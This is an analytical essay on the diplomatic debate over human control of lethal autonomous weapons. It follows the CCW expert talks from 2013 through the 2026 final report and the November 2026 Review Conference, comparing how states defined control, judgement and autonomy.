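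The Group's consensus texts were more cautious than its discussions. The Group listed ten possible guiding principles in 2018, and states agreed on eleven in 2019. The 2018 list requires states to retain "human responsibility" for decisions on using weapons, because they cannot transfer accountability to machines. The principle added in 2019 concerns "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that its use complies with the law. Neither list requires human control. The nearest wording is a "responsible chain of human command and control", which describes a military hierarchy and which a military could meet without anyone watching the weapon.

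### The American preference for "judgment"

The United States had set its own standard in November 2012, five months before the campaign's public launch. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The 2023 update kept this wording. The directive does not define the appropriate level, but weapons that use autonomy in new ways generally need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before deployment.

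Firlej and Taeihagh explain that American officials avoided the word "control" because it might imply a tool that depends on constant human input. They read the directive as relying mainly on control through design, with some direct control added. For example, a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time its users intended must stop or ask an operator for further input.

The United States defended this approach at length in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), writing that the main issue was whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. An accidental attack on civilians fails this test, and an attack on an approved target may also fail it if the two sides have agreed to a ceasefire since the approval.

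They argue that a person can have control without exercising judgement, like their operator who approves strikes by reflex. They also argue that a machine can serve a person's intentions better by taking control away. The US Air Force's ground-collision system, for example, takes over an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground, as any pilot would want, and then hands it back.

The officials added, under the heading "The Misplaced Focus of 'Human Control'", that control is a means of following the law and should not be "an end in itself". But they also argued that autonomous functions can enhance "human control over the use of force", because programming and sensors let people decide when, where and how force is applied without steering the weapon. They were objecting to control in the sense of operating a weapon, while claiming that autonomy could increase control over its effects.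 Article 36 had already accepted much of this when it discussed sensor-fused weapons. Roff had told diplomats in December 2016 that the American standard and meaningful human control were essentially the same.

The two standards overlap, but Roff's conclusion goes too far. Roff and Moyes wanted a fresh human judgement for each attack, at a level where someone knows the time and place. The American standard, "appropriate", sets no such minimum, and American officials wrote that in some cases "less human involvement might be more appropriate". *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) describes using autonomous functions to attack specific targets that the operator did not know of when activating the weapon. Whether that meets Roff and Moyes's standard depends on how large an area and how long a period the operator's judgement has to cover, which the American standard does not specify.

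### British assurances and China's five features

Britain promised in 2013 that its weapons would always be under human control. It also promised never to build autonomous weapons, a promise that was easy to keep because Britain counted a weapon as autonomous only if it could understand intent. Under that definition, a missile that picks out a tank by itself is automated rather than autonomous, however little anyone supervises it. A House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence later criticised the definition for differing from those used elsewhere.

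British officials tried to explain what they meant by control. In August 2018 they gave the Group a paper on human control over both weapon development and targeting. By 2021, according to Kakko, they were using the phrase "meaningful human involvement" instead. They may have meant the same thing, but the new phrase, read literally, is easier to satisfy.

China went furthest in narrowing the subject. A position paper it submitted in April 2018, which Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes, gives lethal autonomous weapons five features:

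- They are lethal.
- They operate without human intervention and control "during the entire process of executing a task".
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond human expectations.

Kania points out that a weapon would fall outside this definition if it had even limited human involvement, an off switch, or the ability to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. On 13 April 2018, China announced that it wanted to negotiate a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. The same day, its air force published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms.

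China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) made the five features the definition of "unacceptable" weapons, which states could ban. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous but are "always under human control", and people can suspend them at any time. Many weapons fit neither category. For example, a munition that searches for radars and cannot be recalled is not "acceptable", because nobody can suspend it. But if it attacks only radars and does not learn, it is not "unacceptable" either, because a weapon must have all five features to be in that category and this one lacks two.

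The proposed ban would also add little to existing law, which already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. It would apply only to a weapon that armies have little reason to want, because nobody could aim it, stop it or predict what it would become.

### Defining weapons by the absence of a person

If the talks confused human involvement with human control, the effect may show in how autonomous weapons were defined. Many definitions depended on the absence of a person. *When stigmatization does not work* (Solovyeva and Hynek, 2023) quotes the campaign's 2013 call for action, which sought to prohibit "taking a human out-of-the-loop". Proposals in the Group's 2018 report include systems that attack "without human intervention" and systems that work "without any participation of an operator".

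The Pentagon's 2012 definition also rests on the absence of human intervention after activation, so campaigners did not impose this kind of definition on everyone else. The Pentagon plainly did not think that such a weapon was out of control. The definition only describes what happens after activation, and it is a mistake to infer from it that nobody controls the weapon.

In a briefing before the April 2018 meeting, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) asked states to define autonomous weapons as systems "operating without meaningful human control" when they identify, select and attack targets. Every autonomous weapon would then lack meaningful human control by definition. Governments would still have to argue about control when deciding which real weapons the definition covers.

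A statement by African states that month shows how easily the two approaches could be confused. They wrote that "LAWS that are not under human control should be banned", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018). This could mean that all such weapons lack human control and should be banned, or that states should ban only the ones that lack it. A close-in gun that fires only at missiles might be illegal on one reading and legal on the other. The Group discussed whether such guns fell within its mandate but did not settle the question.

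### One phrase with several meanings

There is better evidence that governments used the same language for different things. Gill arranged the terms that delegations had used in 2018 into a table with interchangeable parts. Its columns held four verbs, such as "maintaining" or "ensuring", six qualifiers, such as "meaningful" or "sufficient", and eight nouns, which together make 192 possible phrases. "Participation", "involvement", "control" and "judgment" all appear in the same column.

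Some observers thought the choice of term mattered little. At a side event in April 2018, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said that a basic consensus lay behind the different terms, as Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems* (2018) reports. Kakko also considers the terms essentially the same, because they all refer to the human role. But a person can have a role without having control, like the operator with the light and the button in Article 36's example. A government that relied on such an operator could keep a promise to maintain human participation but not a promise of substantive human control.

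China's announcement in April 2018 shows the practical effect of treating human involvement and human control as one. That month the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots added four countries, including China and Austria, to its list of those calling for a ban, bringing the total to 26. Austria wanted to negotiate a treaty that would guarantee human control over a weapon's critical functions. China wanted to ban the use of weapons that operate with no human intervention at any stage, a definition that would cover almost no real weapons. The campaign noted that China's call covered only use, but the list of 26 still made agreement look wider than it was.

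Not all states accepted the phrase "human control", and they never agreed on it in a formal text. Kakko writes that the 2019 principles explicitly mention human control, but the two principles Kakko quotes as evidence refer to "human-machine interaction" and a "chain of human command and control". In 2021, by Kakko's account, Israel spoke of "appropriate human involvement", the United States wanted to replace "human control" with "responsible governance", and Russia said that meaningful human control merely politicised the discussion. States agreed only to the extent that no government would publicly defend a weapon completely outside human control.

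### "A human in the loop" as reassurance

American officials sometimes promised more human involvement than their policy required. An essay in Providence, an American magazine on religion and foreign policy, describes panel after panel at which defence officials told worried audiences that Pentagon policy would always keep a human in the loop. Its author writes that this "is not now, nor has it ever been" the policy. The one exception concerns nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promises to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or stop using them.

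The reassurance is misleading about policy, since Directive 3000.09 allows weapons that select and engage targets without an operator's approval. It also gives the audience little reason to feel safer. An official could have described the testing, training and senior reviews that the Pentagon uses to control such weapons, but these take longer to explain and sound less comforting than saying that an operator approves each attack.

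This is one insider's account, and it does not establish how often officials said this or why. The talks in Geneva may have had little influence on what they said. Engineers had used the language of loops since the 1960s, and films had made the public afraid of machines acting alone. The campaign's early promise to stop governments "taking a human out-of-the-loop" probably made the answer more tempting. But in 2018 some delegations in Geneva warned against treating "human in the loop" as a "silver bullet", because no single notion could describe everything people do over a weapon's life.

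### The last approval and the decisions before it

Merel Ekelhof, who researches military targeting, argues in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018) that the debate concentrated too much on the operator. Ekelhof spoke with more than 50 practitioners, and illustrates the problem with an ordinary mission by a piloted F-16 carrying satellite-guided bombs.

A pilot is sent to bomb a military compound that intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved as a target. Before take-off, the pilot receives the compound's coordinates, a description, an estimate of civilian harm and a list of recommended weapons. The night is cloudy, with heavy rain, so the pilot will probably never see the compound. The pilot flies to the release area, the computer suggests when to drop the bomb, and the pilot presses a switch. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses whether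 the attack is lawful.

People could disagree about whether the pilot has meaningful control. Some could say no, because pressing a switch when a computer suggests it is close to what Article 36 warned about, while others could say that the pilot has enough information to expect a particular effect on a known target. Ekelhof thinks this is the wrong question. Several people made the important decisions at different stages, so it makes more sense to ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls its attacks. Ekelhof calls this "distributed control".

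The example is strong because nobody regards the weapon in it as autonomous. An ordinary air strike may fail a standard of human control that focuses on the operator. If the standard also counts the planners' work, planning may help control an autonomous weapon too. But the compound in this strike is a fixed target that people chose in advance. When a weapon searches for its own targets, planners can approve only a type of target and an area, so more is left to decide after launch.

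Ekelhof's criticism is only partly right as a description of the talks, and it fits the campaign's demands better than the Group's discussions. The campaign did ask for human control over the selection and engagement of targets in "each individual attack". But in March 2018 it also asked states to identify the "touchpoints" at which people exercise control, and by April the chair's diagram covered research, testing and deployment as well as use. The 2018 American paper recommended considering every touchpoint.

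However, the diagram traces a weapon from the laboratory to the battlefield, while Ekelhof describes decisions about a target, from the first intelligence report to the strike. Staff often develop and approve a target before anyone has chosen a weapon for it. The Group's mandate covered lethal autonomous weapons, so it had less reason to examine that work, although some delegations mentioned decision-support software. The failures at Minab, where outdated records led to a strike on a school, happened mostly in the part of the process that the diagram barely covers.

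Even officials who wanted a broad view could still focus on the operator. The American paper cites accidental shootdowns by Patriot batteries as evidence that failures often result from operator error, which better training could prevent. But the British inquiry into the Tornado's loss also blamed the system's classification criteria, which the operators that day had not chosen.

### Whether the open phrase helped

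Defenders of "meaningful human control" can argue that the term was useful because governments meant different things by it. Moyes had called it a political concept for bringing governments into talks. The term turned discussion to people, whom every delegation understood, and let opponents and supporters of a ban work on the same questions. Kakko, who wants states to accept the term and stop arguing about wording, adds that it need not rule out autonomous weapons and might even make their lawful use possible.

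The record supports part of this defence. The talks moved from an unproductive dispute about machine intelligence to fairly concrete questions about testing, operators' knowledge and the ability to intervene. Governments that rejected the phrase still had to explain what they would use instead, and the American paper of 2018 is clearer than most of what came before it.

The phrase "human control" was probably not what led governments to discuss autonomous weapons. In May 2013, no state was using it as a standard, yet none opposed further discussion. A phrase so open to interpretation also becomes less useful once negotiators have to write rules. A delegation can support "human control" in a speech without deciding whether a gun that runs unwatched for an hour complies, but an army has to know before it uses the gun.

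### Why progress was slow

In Kakko's view, the eleven principles were still the most significant agreement by the end of 2021, after eight years of talks. Confusion over terms may be one reason the talks had not achieved more. If it were the main reason, the governments that best understood the difference between involvement and control should have been the most willing to agree on rules. In a 2018 paper, the United States drew the distinction more sharply than almost anyone, but it also opposed new international standards, arguing that technology would soon make them obsolete. Britain had rejected a ban in 2013, before talk of human control had spread among governments.

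Military interest explains these positions better. France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States rejected negotiations on new law in April 2018, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018). These countries have advanced arms industries, and Kania finds it unsurprising that major militaries hesitate to limit a technology their rivals are pursuing. A government with such an interest may also find it convenient to keep debating definitions. But a government could also oppose a treaty in good faith, because it believes existing law is enough.

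The consensus rule gave these governments a veto. In November 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused a handful of military powers, "most notably Russia and the United States", of abusing the rule to hold back what most states wanted, and complained that two weeks of meetings a year were far too few. But the rule alone cannot explain the lack of an agreement, because states had banned blinding laser weapons under the same treaty. The rule prevents an agreement only when at least one government objects, and blinding lasers evidently mattered less to the major powers than autonomy does.

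Solovyeva and Hynek put more of the blame on the campaign. They argue that it tried to stigmatise autonomous weapons as earlier campaigns had stigmatised landmines and cluster munitions, although autonomy is a much more complicated category. Images from science fiction won public support but made it easier for opponents to dismiss the case for a ban. They suggest a less ambitious debate, led by experts and aimed at what every side can accept. The CCW talks already resembled this in many ways. They included years of expert panels, required every state to accept the result, and produced eleven general principles.

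Terminology probably affected what governments could agree to more than their willingness to agree. While "human control" could mean either a button or a whole system of testing and limits, reluctant governments could object that it was too vague, and willing ones could not easily show what it would require. But better wording alone was unlikely to overcome the resistance. Israel, Russia and the United States also opposed a later draft that combined the two favoured terms as "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

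## What states agreed and disputed about human control, 2024 to 2026

In 2023 states gave the Group of Governmental Experts the more concrete task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument" on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the work and later described it to the committee preparing the CCW's next Review Conference, in remarks transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Over three years the Group met formally for 30 days, working mostly on a "rolling text", a draft that in den Bosch revised as the talks went on.

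### A definition by absence, and control by limits

The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines lethal autonomous weapon systems by a lack of human involvement, as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still meets the definition if an operator has set the parameters of its targets, so setting limits in advance does not count as intervention.

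The draft then states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed for the use and effects of these weapons to comply with the law. The draft is not a complete ban, because it lists conditions for using the weapons. It would be one if control meant intervening in the choice of targets, since no weapon that fits the definition could then meet the requirement. The drafters must therefore have assumed that people can control a weapon without taking part in its attacks. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had proposed the opposite in 2018, when it asked states to define autonomous weapons as weapons without meaningful human control.

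The draft lists five measures through which states "should" ensure judgement and control.

Under measure A, a responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations, especially regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The draft sets no time for this assessment, so a commander could make it before switching the weapon on. The measure also calls for due regard for ethical considerations, which leaves some room for objections unrelated to a weapon's effects.

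Under Measure B, the people responsible for using the weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. McFarland and Wood rely on these limits in their case for unwatched weapons. The draft sets no maximum for any of them. A ten-minute search of one field and a week-long search of a province are both limited in duration and area, so the test is whether anyone can anticipate the effects.

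Measure C stops the weapon from undoing those limits. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. The measure requires human intervention only for such changes.

Measure D calls for a way to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" a mechanism for it to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "or" makes a person's ability to stop the weapon optional. A munition that nobody can recall is acceptable if it destroys itself when it finds no target, like the anti-tank shell that diplomats had heard about in 2018.

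Measure E would confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and restrict its use to "military objects". Taken literally, that wording rules out attacks on soldiers, who are not objects, although the stated purpose is to protect civilians. Reviewing a later draft before the Group's final session, the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommended more explicit rules that would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly and restrict the others to objectives that are military by nature.

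None of the five measures requires anyone to approve each target or to watch the weapon. The draft's strictest provision on control is a separate prohibition on using such a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances.

The drafters also recognised that people can be present without exercising much control. They asked states to reduce automation bias as far as possible and to provide interfaces that operators can understand.

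This agreement was still provisional, because the Group had decided that no part of the text would have consensus until all of it did.

### Does anyone have to be there?

Delegations had debated the underlying question at an online consultation on 28 May 2025 (Varella, 2025, *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*). In den Bosch asked whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance beforehand.

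Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said direct control is not always necessary. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects a target. France said people could exercise it through programming and through limits on a mission's time, space and objectives, but that an operator must be able to monitor the weapon's reliability during deployment. In some situations, France also wanted more direct control, such as deactivating the weapon where feasible.

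Russia agreed that control can be indirect and listed much the same limits as the December draft later did, but it wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. Russia and Germany agreed on what can count as control but disagreed on whether other governments should have any say in a state's choice.

The Red Cross argued that people must control a weapon's effects but need not have direct physical control of the weapon at all times. It said states should secure control over effects through a combination of prohibitions and restrictions. Austria insisted that people need control in both the development and engagement phases. It described indirect control as control of a different quality, not simply control exercised earlier.

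Human Rights Watch complained that nobody had properly defined "direct" and "indirect". It pointed out that a kill switch helps only if the operator has time to use it, and that the effectiveness of limits set in advance depends on how early people set them. "To be meaningful, human control should be exercised at the time of attack," it said, "not long before." It argued that judging proportionality requires a person to weigh civilian harm against military advantage in circumstances that change quickly.

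This position is less demanding than the organisation's 2016 definition, which required a person to select the target and decide when to fire. How much less depends on when an attack begins. If it begins at activation, as Boulanin and colleagues hold, a commander who judges the situation carefully and then releases a weapon for five minutes has exercised control at the time of attack, while one who releases it for ten hours has done so only at the start. If the attack begins when the weapon picks out a target, even the commander who releases it for five minutes has not exercised control at the time of attack.

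Several delegations thought the level of human control a weapon needs should vary with the setting. Ireland suggested that a weapon on the open sea, with few civilians around, might need less direct control than one in a city, and that people need to exercise more judgement when targets are hard to tell from civilians. Human Rights Watch objected that weapons spread, so a system that armies accept because it operates far from civilians may later be used among them. It also wanted the level of human control to determine where a weapon is acceptable, and thought these delegations were instead letting the setting determine the level of control. The risk of spread is real, and it is a reason to enforce limits on where armies use a weapon, or to ban the weapon if those limits cannot be enforced, but it does not show that nobody controls the weapon at sea.

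### Judgement, control and the American objection

The term "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was a compromise. Austria and Belgium would have preferred "meaningful", while the United States objected to the whole term. The United States told the meeting that the term was new, that international humanitarian law contained no such requirement, and that states understood human control and related terms differently. It said that putting judgement and control in "a single package" would add to the possible readings.

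The meeting itself supplied evidence for the American complaint, because delegations that explained the two words explained them differently.

| Delegation | Control | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Directly operating and engaging with the weapon, with human oversight throughout targeting | Deciding when, how and under what conditions to use the weapon |
| Australia | Measures that determine the weapon's effects, from design and testing to setting its parameters | Decisions by commanders, such as whether to use a particular weapon in an operation |
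| United Kingdom | Ensuring human intervention across the weapon's life and controlling its effects in use | The ability to decide, or to form an objective opinion, about what to do |
| Mexico | Control over how the weapon operates, and especially over its effects | Weighing legal and ethical considerations against the expected use of force |

South Africa uses "control" to mean something close to human involvement, while Australia uses it to mean something close to control over a weapon's effects. An army that relied on testing the weapon and fencing off the area, with nobody watching, might meet Australia's definition but not South Africa's. Germany complicated the debate further by treating judgement as an element of control.

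Britain conceded that the law does not require human control as such, but said people cannot ensure compliance without it. The non-profit Article 36 called the term "human control" an "overarching shorthand" and said it would need specific obligations to give it substance. South Korea wanted a footnote or a one-page explanation if the term stayed.

The United States also wanted specific measures. It proposed spelling out the existing legal rules and the steps that would help armies follow them, and accepted that controlling a weapon is one such step. It agreed with Article 36 that the text would regulate autonomous weapons mainly through detailed provisions, but the two disagreed about whether it should also contain a general requirement of human control. Without that requirement, an army could follow every listed step and still be unable to make a weapon do what it intended, but if the text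 included it, governments would keep arguing about what it adds.

### What the final report covers

The Group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus. The official date is 4 September 2026, but the meeting ran into the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). In den Bosch had told delegates that they would "stop the clock".

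Aurel Sari's essay *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the definition in paragraph 25, which describes the weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

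The definition still depends on the absence of human involvement, but it now concerns what a weapon can do. Before the adoption, in den Bosch put on record the Group's understanding that a weapon's purpose and primary function do not matter, and said the Group had considered and rejected proposals framed in those terms, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript. A gun built to shoot down missiles would therefore seem to be covered if it could also shoot down a crewed aircraft. So would a weapon that can attack by itself but that its users have set to wait for an operator's approval.

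He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular enemy formation. A weapon that attacks a class of targets, and selects what to hit within that class, still falls under the definition. The definition therefore seems to exclude a missile aimed at one known column of tanks but include a munition sent to find any tanks in a valley. Moyes had tried to draw a similar line in 2016, when he discussed how many vehicles a single attack may include.

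States had earlier disagreed over the word "identifying". The draft of May 2025 mentioned only selecting and engaging. Israel, South Korea and Singapore wanted "identify" restored, and the United States argued that it separates modern weapons from simple contact mines, which explode without identifying anything. Austria replied that if the word returned, only one of the five loitering munitions given as examples in the chair's background paper would still count as autonomous. The United States thought loitering munitions generally could identify their targets. The states disagreed about what identification involves, and the final definition includes the word without resolving that disagreement.

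Sari (2026) sees a similar problem in "operating together". Drafts had required the technology to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon, and one that Sari quotes also said the weapon could act "without intervention by a human operating the system". In den Bosch thought the final wording meant the same, but Sari disagrees. In a military network, one sensor may spot a target, a program may analyse it and any of several weapons may fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. A distant sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could contribute, and states might then have to review its legality as they would a weapon's.

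### "Control and human judgement"

By June 2026 the draft called for "human judgement and control". The final report has "control and human judgement", so "human" no longer clearly applies to control.

*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, attributes the change to the United States and others. Portugal and Pakistan were among those who defended the older order, fearing that "control" on its own could include control by a machine with no human involved. In September 2025, Pakistan had defined judgement as deciding whether a target is lawful, whether civilian harm would be excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. It defined control as the ability to put that judgement into effect by starting or stopping an attack, changing its method or target, or fixing the area, duration and target characteristics beforehand.

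The United States had argued in 2018 that a machine can sometimes serve a person's intentions better by taking control, as when software pulls an aircraft out of a dive. On that view, it makes sense to require human judgement without specifying who or what exercises control. But a rule for weapons has to make somebody responsible for ensuring that the machine serves those intentions. Pakistan's definition did this while allowing people to exercise control through limits set in advance, so the older phrase need not have required anyone to watch the weapon. Human Rights Watch summarised the final report as affirming that "human control and judgment are required", which applies "human" to control more clearly than the report's own wording does.

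Paragraph 36 seems to set out how people exercise this control. Before the adoption, Türkiye put on record its understanding that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human being has "previously authorized". Including self-protection could make this reading very broad, because if a drone may strike whatever threatens it, its users may not know in advance what kinds of target it will attack.

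Türkiye added that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" of a weapon throughout its use. Hardly anyone had asked for constant control. The December draft did not require it, the Red Cross had disclaimed it, and even Human Rights Watch had spoken only of control at the time of attack. Türkiye's other reservations mattered more in practice. It denied that the work should lead to a binding treaty, and it said that provisions using the word "must" applied to each state only to the extent of its existing obligations.

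### What the drafts had and the final report lacks

Hankyoreh 21 compared the final report with the draft of 5 June 2026, and Human Rights Watch also listed the provisions that had been removed. Several of them had already appeared in the December draft.

| Missing from the final report | Where it had appeared |
|---|---|
| Prohibition on use if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | December 2025 and June 2026 drafts |
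| Rule against making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law | December 2025 and June 2026 drafts |
| Limit on the number of engagements | December 2025 and June 2026 drafts |
| Bar on significant changes to mission parameters without a person | December 2025 and June 2026 drafts |
| Review of later modifications that affect targeting | December 2025 and June 2026 drafts |
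| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | June 2026 draft |
| Reference to ethical considerations | December 2025 draft |

The entry on mission parameters is uncertain. Hankyoreh 21 reports that the Group removed the bar, but Türkiye's remarks on paragraph 36(d) a few hours before the adoption imply that the text still contained some rule about mission parameters. Delegates may have dropped it that evening or kept a weaker version.

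Human Rights Watch adds that the Group removed references to design and development and narrowed the text's scope from international law as a whole to international humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes to provisions that most states supported.

In den Bosch had cut one of these provisions himself, the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September session, he did so because some delegations objected to "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken states' existing obligations. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum and warned against further deletions. That version still contained the disputed terms in the paragraph on predictability, with added explanations of their meaning,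 but the terms were gone by the end of the next day.

Russia, India and Israel had complained that terms such as explainability and traceability were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham replied with definitions. Traceability, for example, means recording, keeping and being able to reconstruct a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Türkiye thought it unrealistic to demand absolute predictability from systems that learn. Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for this. Italy argued that people who understand how a system reaches its results can better find its biases and prevent unintended attacks.

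Israel and the United States objected to the prohibition on unforeseeable effects for reasons that are hard to reconcile. Israel said the law requires an attacker to make a reasonable estimate of the expected harm from the information available, but does not make foreseeing the weapon's own effects a condition of lawful use, which would mean the clause went beyond existing law. The United States said the clause repeated another provision, under which states may use these weapons only in accordance with the law. Austria defended the clause, saying that it fully reflected existing law and that no delegation had previously questioned it.

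Austria's reading fits the wording better, because the clause called for people to anticipate and limit effects only "as required by IHL". IHL still binds armies without the clause, so removing it does not legalise any attack. But the removal matters for control because, if nobody is going to intervene during an attack, people's control depends on what they can foresee and the limits they set, and the Group removed provisions on both.

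Some of this remains in weaker form. In den Bosch told the preparatory committee that the report requires that people be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons, and that it includes measures on risk and accountability. Human Rights Watch says the report keeps restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law.

### Software that only proposes targets

The programs Lavender and Maven proposed targets in Gaza and Iran for people to approve. Neither the drafts nor the final definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system would cover them, because such a system must be able to engage a target without human intervention.

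Suppose two armies buy the same program for recognising vehicles. One puts it in a drone that searches a single square kilometre of desert for ten minutes and attacks what it finds. The other uses it to list targets, and an officer approves a thousand of them, spending 20 seconds on each. Only the drone is a lethal autonomous weapon system. The list falls outside the definition because an officer approves the targets, even if the officer has no way to tell good targets from bad ones.

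The exclusion could also encourage armies to add approvals that accomplish nothing. If a manufacturer made a drone physically unable to fire until an operator pressed a button, the drone would fall outside the definition and the rules would not apply, however little the operator knew. The emphasis on capability closes only part of this loophole, by covering drones that can fire unaided but whose users choose to require approval.

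The December draft applied its provisions on automation bias and understandable interfaces to weapons that do not need anyone's approval, even though people who approve a machine's proposals probably need those provisions most.

One reason to leave such software out is that the Group's mandate concerned autonomous weapons. Another is that the law already obliges people who approve attacks to verify their targets. A definition that covered every program used in targeting would also include maps, databases and translation software, and might have made consensus impossible. A narrower definition would cover any attack in which software selects the target, whether or not a person then approves it.

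A rule based on Sharkey's scale, which rejects mere approval, would do this. Civil society groups also raised the wider subject in Geneva. The official programme on the meeting page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists an event on 1 September 2026 about human control and "Military AI Beyond Weapons", hosted by the South Korean peace group PEACEMOMO and the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung. In March, ThePrint had reported growing concern about AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza.

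Sari's point about networks also suggests that a program that recommends targets might count as one of the "technological components operating together" if it can pass its results to a weapon that attacks by itself, but not if it is connected only to a screen. States would have to decide whether they meant this, since the report does not settle it.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the Group's set of elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Governments drew different conclusions from the report when the preparatory committee discussed it in September. Austria regretted that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but wanted negotiations to start from what remained. "Humans must always remain in control over autonomous weapons systems," its delegate said. Russia called human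 control an important element in complying with the law and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. China welcomed the report, supported developing rules for emerging technologies within the CCW, and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

Support for negotiations had grown. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties (about 55%). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that by the middle of the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the second includes states that were only open to negotiations.

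On 18 November, during the conference, the ICRC urged governments to act promptly to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law governs the technology.

The conference ended on 21 November. It gave the Group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an international instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a treaty. States will decide only after the drafting is finished whether the result will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended this as a "significant step forward" and said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The Red Cross regretted the outcome, and Stop Killer Robots criticised it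 as a diluted mandate that delays prohibitions on weapons that target people.

The two sides no longer disagree much about whether a person must take part in every attack. Russia and Germany both accept indirect control, but Russia wants to choose its own methods. The United States and Türkiye resist reading any new legal standard into the text. The Group has until the end of 2028 to recommend whether its provisions on control should be binding, and any state party can again withhold its consent.
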